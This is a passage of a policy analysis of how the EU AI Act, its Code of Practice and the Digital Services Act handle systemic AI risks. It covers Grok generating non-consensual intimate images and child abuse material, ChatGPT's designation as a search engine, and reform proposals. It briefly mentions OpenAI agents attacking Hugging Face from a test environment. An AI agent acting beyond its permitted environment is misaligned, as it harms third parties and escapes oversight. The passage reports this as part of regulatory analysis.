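X's three annual risk reports are public, so Vergnolle could read them and find that none assessed Grok. But if xAI left a risk out of the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, outsiders might never learn of it.

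However, the AI Act covers some dangers that the DSA would miss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, not through a platform or search engine, so a DSA assessment would not have covered that risk.

### The images under the Code of Practice

xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and no other, and this is the chapter that matters here. Its Appendix 1.1 names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples a signatory must draw on when it lists possible risks. Neither is among the four mandatory risks, so xAI could drop them if it judged that they were not specific to high-impact capabilities.

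It would have a serious argument, because "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, existed long before Grok and ran on much weaker models. The AI Office could answer that a better model produces more realistic pictures and needs only one typed sentence. But the scale of the abuse in January probably had more to do with X, where millions of users could reach the tool from any photo, than with Grok's capabilities.

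It is also unclear which model xAI would have to assess. In December 2024 it introduced an image generator, Aurora, as a separate model that Grok could use. If the image generator isn't itself in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office would have to treat it as one of the Grok language model's tools. The Code supports this approach because it requires testers to give a model the kinds of tools it will have in real products.

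The Code also requires signatories to give appropriate resources to the people who manage systemic risk. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. If both figures are right, the team was far too small even for the four mandatory risks. But the Commission couldn't fine xAI at the time, because its power to impose fines under the model rules began only in August 2026.

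### The images under the DSA

The case against X is stronger under the DSA than under the AI Act. Child sexual abuse material is illegal content, and fake nudes of women come under gender-based violence even where national law doesn't prohibit them. The Commission doesn't have to prove that Grok is more dangerous than an older model.

X's best defence would be that Grok is a separate product made by another company, so X's reports only had to cover the social network. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and found that xAI offers Grok in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system", and that X had to assess it in either case. This seems right for the version that replies to posts on X, but it is less obvious for Grok's own website, where someone can make a picture and share it on a different platform.

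X's reports were also weak on the risks they did include. Vergnolle writes that they treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling what minors can access. That approach would miss a child who has never used X but whose photo appears in a parent's post. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk.

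### The ban since 2 December 2026

The Digital Omnibus added two practices to the AI Act's list of prohibitions. Under the new Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), as the European Union's amending regulation sets them out, nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates:

- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent;
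- child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence, for example for police work.

A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second rule is the one that matters for Grok, because xAI can say it built a general image editor. Suitable safeguards could include removing certain training data, refusing requests, filtering results and correcting misuse that users report. One user getting past the safeguards does not automatically put the provider in breach.

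The ban has no compute threshold and no minimum number of users, so it covers a nudification app run by two people as well as Grok. Nobody has to decide whether the harm is "systemic" or specific to advanced models for the ban to apply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.4 billion, compared with €1.2 billion under the DSA and €600 million for a breach of Article 55.

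However, the ban would not cover many of the January pictures. Recital 12 of the amending regulation excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. If someone uses Grok to put a colleague in a bikini without her consent, the picture may humiliate her, but it falls outside the ban. X may still have to treat the spread of such pictures as a systemic risk under the DSA, because Article 34 also covers legal content that harms people.

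The ban on *use* applies only to deployers, so it doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate for private amusement. Criminal law can cover such a teenager. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to create and publicly share fake sexual images without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm.

Many providers of nudification tools may ignore the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The DSA helps again when their operators are hard to identify or fine. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on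 AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. An app removed from both app stores and search results loses most of its customers, even if nobody finds its owner.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Whether an image editor like Grok can stay on the market will depend on its safeguards, and the guidelines may clarify which safeguards are adequate.

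### How the two laws fit together

A model built into a very large platform falls under both laws. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid duplicate work. It says that because such a model is subject to the DSA's risk management rules, the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

The recital leaves the AI Act's duties in place for risks the DSA doesn't mention, such as loss of control over a model. But the DSA does cover illegal content, so on a literal reading this exception doesn't apply to the Grok images. xAI could then claim that it is presumed to have met its AI Act duties regarding these images, even though X never assessed Grok.

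A court would probably reject that claim. The presumption can be rebutted, and it makes sense only if the platform has done the risk management that the DSA requires. It appears only in a recital of the AI Act, which can't cancel the duties that Article 55 imposes on xAI. The recital also covers only models embedded in a platform, while xAI offers Grok through its own app and sells access to other companies.

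Article 75, as adopted in the Omnibus, makes the AI Office the sole enforcer of the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated very large platform or search engine. The Office also supervises most systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model. Grok on X meets both conditions. If a small firm's chatbot were built into Instagram, the AI Office would supervise that firm too. A shop that used the same chatbot to answer customers would stay under its national authority.

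This lets the Commission enforce both laws, but through separate procedures. Under Recital 32 of the amending regulation, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit are the "first point of entry" for judging an AI system on a large platform. The Commission officials who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office can still investigate and punish a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

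Under the same recital, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the DSA investigators documents on Grok's safeguards but refused consent for their reuse, the AI Office would have to request them under its own powers. This protects X from being fined under one law on the basis of evidence it provided under the other, but it can delay an investigation. The authorities must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so the group would not automatically pay the maximum under each law.

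### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA is harder to apply to ChatGPT because ChatGPT isn't part of a social network. The DSA's platform rules cover services that store users' content and spread it to the public, whereas most conversations with ChatGPT are private. But the DSA also covers search engines, and ChatGPT can search the web.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), which is three and a half times the threshold for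 designation.

The designation took a long time. OpenAI had already published a figure of about 120 million for the six months to September 2025.

OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027. It will have to assess ChatGPT's effects on minors, users' mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. Unlike a model provider under the Code, it can't leave out emotional dependence on the grounds that people also grow attached to older chatbots. The first large platforms published their initial assessments about fifteen months after the due date. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028.

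It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the declared user figure covers only search. If a lonely user talks to ChatGPT every night and it never searches the web, OpenAI could argue that these conversations are not part of a search engine. The Commission could reply that Article 34 includes a service's related systems and that people switch between chatting and searching within one conversation. X's failure to assess Grok raises a similar question, so a decision in that case could also settle how much OpenAI has to assess.

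The companion chatbot from the previous section falls outside these rules. Its five million users are far below the threshold. Even with fifty million, it probably wouldn't count as a platform or a search engine, because it doesn't publish conversations or search the web. Its users could become just as dependent as ChatGPT's, so whether the rules cover a chatbot has little to do with the risk of dependence.

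### Does the DSA identify systemic risk better?

Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They call Grok's production of intimate images on X a "nearly perfect example" of a risk that arises when a company builds a model into a large platform. The DSA fits such a case well because its duties depend on a service's reach and require the company to examine how the service is designed and used.

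The Commission has also used the DSA against harms that build up slowly. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless stream of videos could put users into "autopilot mode", in breach of the DSA. TikTok called the finding meritless. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission) reports a further provisional finding in November, about recommendations that draw users into "rabbit holes". Nobody is required to look for this kind of gradual harm in the companion chatbot.

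Critics object that the DSA lists systemic risks without defining them. Hacker and colleagues review this criticism and cite scholars who fear that an open list lets political pressure and negotiation with platforms determine the meaning. Griffin argues that turning such broad concepts into concrete measures involves value judgements and power struggles among regulators, platforms, civil society and experts. Hacker and colleagues also ask whether the system a company has to assess is the whole platform, one recommendation algorithm or everything connected to it. Kaesling and Wolf point out that systemic risks can be hard to distinguish from local ones. A single fake nude at one school is terrible for the victim, but the DSA sets no threshold for how many such cases make the risk systemic. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can describe the same risk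 in incompatible ways, and that nobody has a principled method for choosing between their descriptions.

These are real weaknesses, but a definition like the AI Act's would not have helped much with Grok. Nobody disputes that child sexual abuse material is on the DSA's list. X left Grok out of its reports because of how it defined the boundary of its service, and Article 3(65) does not address that. The lack of a definition will matter more for disputed harms, such as when a chatbot's agreeable answers begin to damage users' mental health.

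Self-assessment is a more serious problem. X rated its own risk as low, and Meta's assessments also seem to have changed little in practice. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that were shown billions of times in total in the EU. The Commission provisionally found that Meta's first four annual reports identified this risk but that the risk stayed largely unchanged. Annual audits had evidently not been enough to force an improvement. The AI Act also relies on self-assessment, and the reports made under it are harder for outsiders to check.

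Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and published these findings 32 months later, in December 2026. Meta can still respond before any fine. X's only DSA fine so far, €120 million in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate ad archive and blocking researchers' access to public data. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). X is still fighting the fine in court, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

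The breach concerning researchers is especially relevant to Grok, because outsiders need a platform's data to measure this kind of abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could sample the images because Grok had posted them publicly, but it could not have sampled images made in private conversations.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The new ban is useful against nudification apps that are too small for the DSA. For Grok, the existing duty to assess a risky feature before launch would have been enough if X had followed it. Grok produced the 3 million pictures in eleven days, too fast for any authority to complete an investigation. The Commission can order interim measures under the DSA in urgent cases. It warned X in January that it might do so, but most of the pictures already existed by then.

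## Proposals for covering more societal risks

Within a year of the Grok images, the EU had banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A ban is appropriate for a product that hardly anyone defends, but not for recruitment software or chatbots, which are useful to most people and whose harm may be visible only across thousands of users. Proposals for dealing with such harm range from rewriting the definition of systemic risk to taking it out of the model rules.

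### Rewriting the definition

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rule that determines which models are subject to duties. They would remove two of the four conditions in the Article 3(65) definition.

| Condition in Article 3(65) | Under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | Dropped; a separate rule decides which models carry duties |
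| It has a significant impact on the Union market | Dropped |
| It has actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Kept |
| It can spread at scale across the value chain | Kept |

The separate rule could still use training compute, or instead benchmark scores, a model's release date or the company's size, so the duties could stay with the same few providers.

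The proposed definition would matter most for false information. Suppose a model answers 50 million questions about medicines a year and gets 1% wrong, while its predecessor got 3% wrong. It is hard to call the risk specific to advanced capabilities, because the new model is safer, but it still gives 500,000 wrong answers a year. Under the proposed definition, the provider would have to consider those errors.

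Environmental damage would also be easier to include without the market condition, because the AI Office wouldn't have to show how climate damage affects the Union market. Hacker and colleagues think environmental damage already qualifies, because the most advanced models, especially those that reason at length, use disproportionate amounts of energy. As a quicker partial remedy, they suggest guidelines stating that "market impact" includes effects on fundamental rights.

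They would also combine risk assessments under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) when a platform contains a general-purpose model. The company would examine how the model changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and whether the combination creates new ones. For Grok, xAI's tests could have shown how often the model agrees to undress someone, and X's data could have shown how many people would see the result. For Bing, Microsoft would have to assess how the chatbot's answers change the way people find information, as well as whether the answers are accurate.

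Companies that already write both assessments could combine them with modest effort. This would be harder when the platform and the model belong to different companies, which would have to share confidential test results. Adopting a new definition would probably be politically harder than combining assessments, because Parliament and Council would have to reopen a law they amended in July 2026, and opponents of a broad definition could use the opportunity to narrow it further.

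A more basic problem is that almost any fault in a popular model could meet the two remaining conditions. Companies and the AI Office would have to choose among dozens of harms, largely out of public view. Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's constitutional concerns about how much political discretion the vague concept of systemic risk already delegates. Their own criteria, such as whether a harm is irreversible or can cascade, could help set priorities, but their proposed changes to Article 3(65) don't include them. The new definition also wouldn't require anyone to test competing companies' models together.

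### Using existing powers

The Commission could do much without new legislation, such as designating a cheap but very popular language model because of its reach. But as with DeepSeek's R1, a provider that signed the Code could then dismiss the model's bias as not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would still have to assess whether the model, though mediocre, helps people build weapons.

Signatories to the Code of Practice look for systemic risks beyond the four they must assess, and they need guidance on how to do this when the AI Office designates a model because of its reach. The AI Office could state that providers of such models should assess the harms that grow with reach. Recital 110 supports this because it links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

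The guidance could also ask every signatory to give a written reason, with evidence, for each example in Appendix 1.1 that it rejects. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of providers' safety choices, which could include these rejected risks. If one company rejected discrimination as a risk by citing a lack of evidence, and another by arguing that older models are equally biased, researchers could check both claims.

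The third element is data on how people use models. The AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed this on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of their Taskforce. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, information on real-world use and behaviour could help with monitoring models after release and assessing systemic risks. The discussion doesn't oblige anyone to collect this data, so the next step would be a common reporting format.

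Such reports can be simple. If 0.2% of a random sample of 100,000 conversations are about ranking job applicants, the true share is very probably between 0.17% and 0.23%. A provider with this result could no longer treat its model's use in recruitment as a remote possibility. Similar figures for medical advice, elections and companionship would show which societal risks deserve a proper study.

But logs record only what people ask and what the model answers, so they leave out what happens afterwards. A provider can see that someone talks to a companion chatbot every night, but would need surveys to find out that she has stopped seeing her friends. If a customer runs a downloaded copy of the model, the provider can't see how it is used. Collecting the data also intrudes on privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Automated sorting and aggregate figures would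 reduce this intrusion but not remove it.

The same meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which let a company consider changing its safety approach when a competitor releases a model that may be unsafe. According to CADE, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The reasoning behind them is especially unsuitable for diffuse harms, because if ten companies each release a biased model on the grounds that the other nine have done so, each can call its own contribution small even though the ten models together affect most applicants.

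These proposals all depend on an interpretation that companies can contest. Guidance can't remove the words "specific to" from Article 3(65), and a signatory that found the AI Office's demands excessive could leave the Code or challenge a fine in court. These limits are not a reason to wait, because the Commission can correct guidelines much faster than lawmakers can correct a law, and a court case would at least settle what the words mean.

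### Making companies pay for harm

Unlike the Act's risk assessments, liability can make a company pay for harm that its tests never detected. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. The directive would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. A rejected applicant, for example, could have used such an order to obtain data on how the recruitment tool performed for different groups. If a company refused to disclose the evidence, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise.

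Several members of the European Parliament want to revisit the subject. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei and Risto Uuk in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Uuk names Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the others who see them. Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap because it has its own rules on disclosing evidence, but discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), says a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

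Kierans and colleagues propose combining liability with certification. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and they would give AI developers a similar cap if an authority certified their safety practices. They also want developers to document unexpected capabilities during training and to set up independent safety boards with the power to halt development. The cap would give companies a reason to seek certification. But as they acknowledge of the nuclear cap, it limits compensation and not the damage, so others would bear any losses above it.

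For diffuse harms, liability has a more serious problem. In the earlier example of the companion chatbot, 2.5% of its five million users withdraw from their friends in a year, compared with 2% of people who don't use it. That is 125,000 users, of whom 100,000 would have withdrawn anyway. Any one of them can show only a 20% chance that the chatbot was the cause:

(2.5 − 2) ÷ 2.5 = 20%

Courts generally require claimants to show that the alleged cause is more likely than not, and many require stronger proof. All 125,000 claimants could therefore lose their cases even though the company had harmed 25,000 people. The abandoned directive wouldn't have solved this, because claimants would still have had to show that the AI's output led to the damage, and its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that liability law acts after the harm and needs other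 regulation alongside it.

### Licensing models and supervising companies

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before training or releasing a model. The AI Act has no such system for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission and, if it has signed the Code, send a Model Report, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. A licence could set conditions that the Code leaves to the company, such as supplying regular data on use or limiting how differently a model scores applicants from different groups.

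Licensing would probably delay the release of AI models in Europe. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access to the most capable AI as crucial for Europe and mainly considers how to secure it from foreign developers. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026). The strategy's supporters want to triple that share by 2030. Until then, American developers could respond to a slow licensing procedure by releasing their models in Europe last.

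The strategy also shows that stronger AI policy doesn't necessarily mean more attention to diffuse harms. It aims to protect people from AI-enabled shocks. It calls AI's effects on the information ecosystem, the environment and child safety important and urgent, but leaves them out of its scope. A licensing authority with the same priorities would examine the risks of weapons and cyberattacks more strictly, but might never consider how AI affects job applicants.

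Supervising whole companies would depart less from current law. Bank supervisors examine who is responsible for risk, whether those people have enough resources and whether managers listen to them. Company-wide supervision would make it harder for an AI company to escape scrutiny by changing models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut down one model and is using another.

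The Code already partly provides for such supervision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret Commitment 8, which requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could use this commitment to ask which manager is responsible for discrimination risks and what budget that manager has. Asking xAI this would have revealed that its safety team had two or three people.

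Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. This resembles the AI Office's plans for embedded evaluation, but would use public officials instead of independent evaluators. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the regulation of advanced AI, including access to models, incident reporting, a power to stop, controls on internal use, and liability. The EU already has rules on the first three, at least for models on the market.

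Company supervision is expensive, and officials who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's view of what is normal. A supervisor who looks at one company at a time also won't notice if well-managed companies sell models that all make the same mistake.

### Keeping the model rules narrow

The opposite proposal is to accept that Chapter V covers only a few severe risks and to say so openly. The Commission could adopt the marginal reading of "specific to" in its guidelines, and the Code could limit its open-ended route for identifying further risks to other potential catastrophes. Data protection, equality, consumer and platform law, along with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, would deal with diffuse harms.

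This would not extend the model rules to any new harm, but it would allow more depth. As a rough illustration, suppose 15 companies each release three systemic-risk models a year, and the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit each work 200 days a year.

| Risks assessed per model | Assessments per year | Working days available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 40 |
| 20 | 900 | 8 |

A specialist with forty days can repeat a company's cyber tests and question the people who ran them, but with eight days she can only read the report and ask for missing pages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Companies would also ration staff time, giving the sixteen additional risks to their best writers rather than to specialists. The Commission provisionally found that Meta's annual DSA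 reports on scam advertisements hardly reduced the risk, which supports this prediction.

Another reason to divide the work among regulators is that they have different expertise. People who can judge whether a model can break into a power company's network seldom know when a hiring criterion is illegal in Portugal. An equality body knows this, and can act against an employer whether the biased tool runs on the most advanced model, a small one or a spreadsheet. If the AI Office ruled on discrimination by models, employers might also treat its approval as a defence. A regulator with four tasks is also easier to hold responsible for failing at one of them.

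Explicitly dividing the risks might also reduce conflict over priorities. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank CEPS, says the debate over AI risks is becoming divisive as fears about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control grow. If each group of risks had its own authority and budget, focusing on one would take less attention away from the other.

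The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers partly support this position. Their joint statement of November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), recommends stronger testing and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while lower-risk uses may proceed faster. But it also recommends vigilance towards individual and systemic risks and effective enforcement of all the relevant EU laws. A narrow chapter is consistent with this advice only if the other laws cover the risks it leaves out and are enforced.

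Existing laws can't address all of these societal risks at present, because most of them depend on someone noticing the harm. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that EU equality law doesn't entitle such an applicant to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. An equality body can investigate that employer, but the bias may come from a model that thousands of others use and that only its provider can fully examine. No authority has a specific duty to look for dependence among users of companion chatbots.

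A narrow chapter would be easier to defend if it required providers to share what they know. Annex XII, which lists what they must tell companies that build on their models, could also cover bias test results and known effects on vulnerable users. The Commission can amend this annex by delegated act in response to technological developments, so the change might not need a new law. The software company, the employer and the equality body would then have better evidence, while the AI Office kept to its four risks. But the provider would still have to run the tests, and an applicant rejected by ten different models would benefit only if some authority compared the results.
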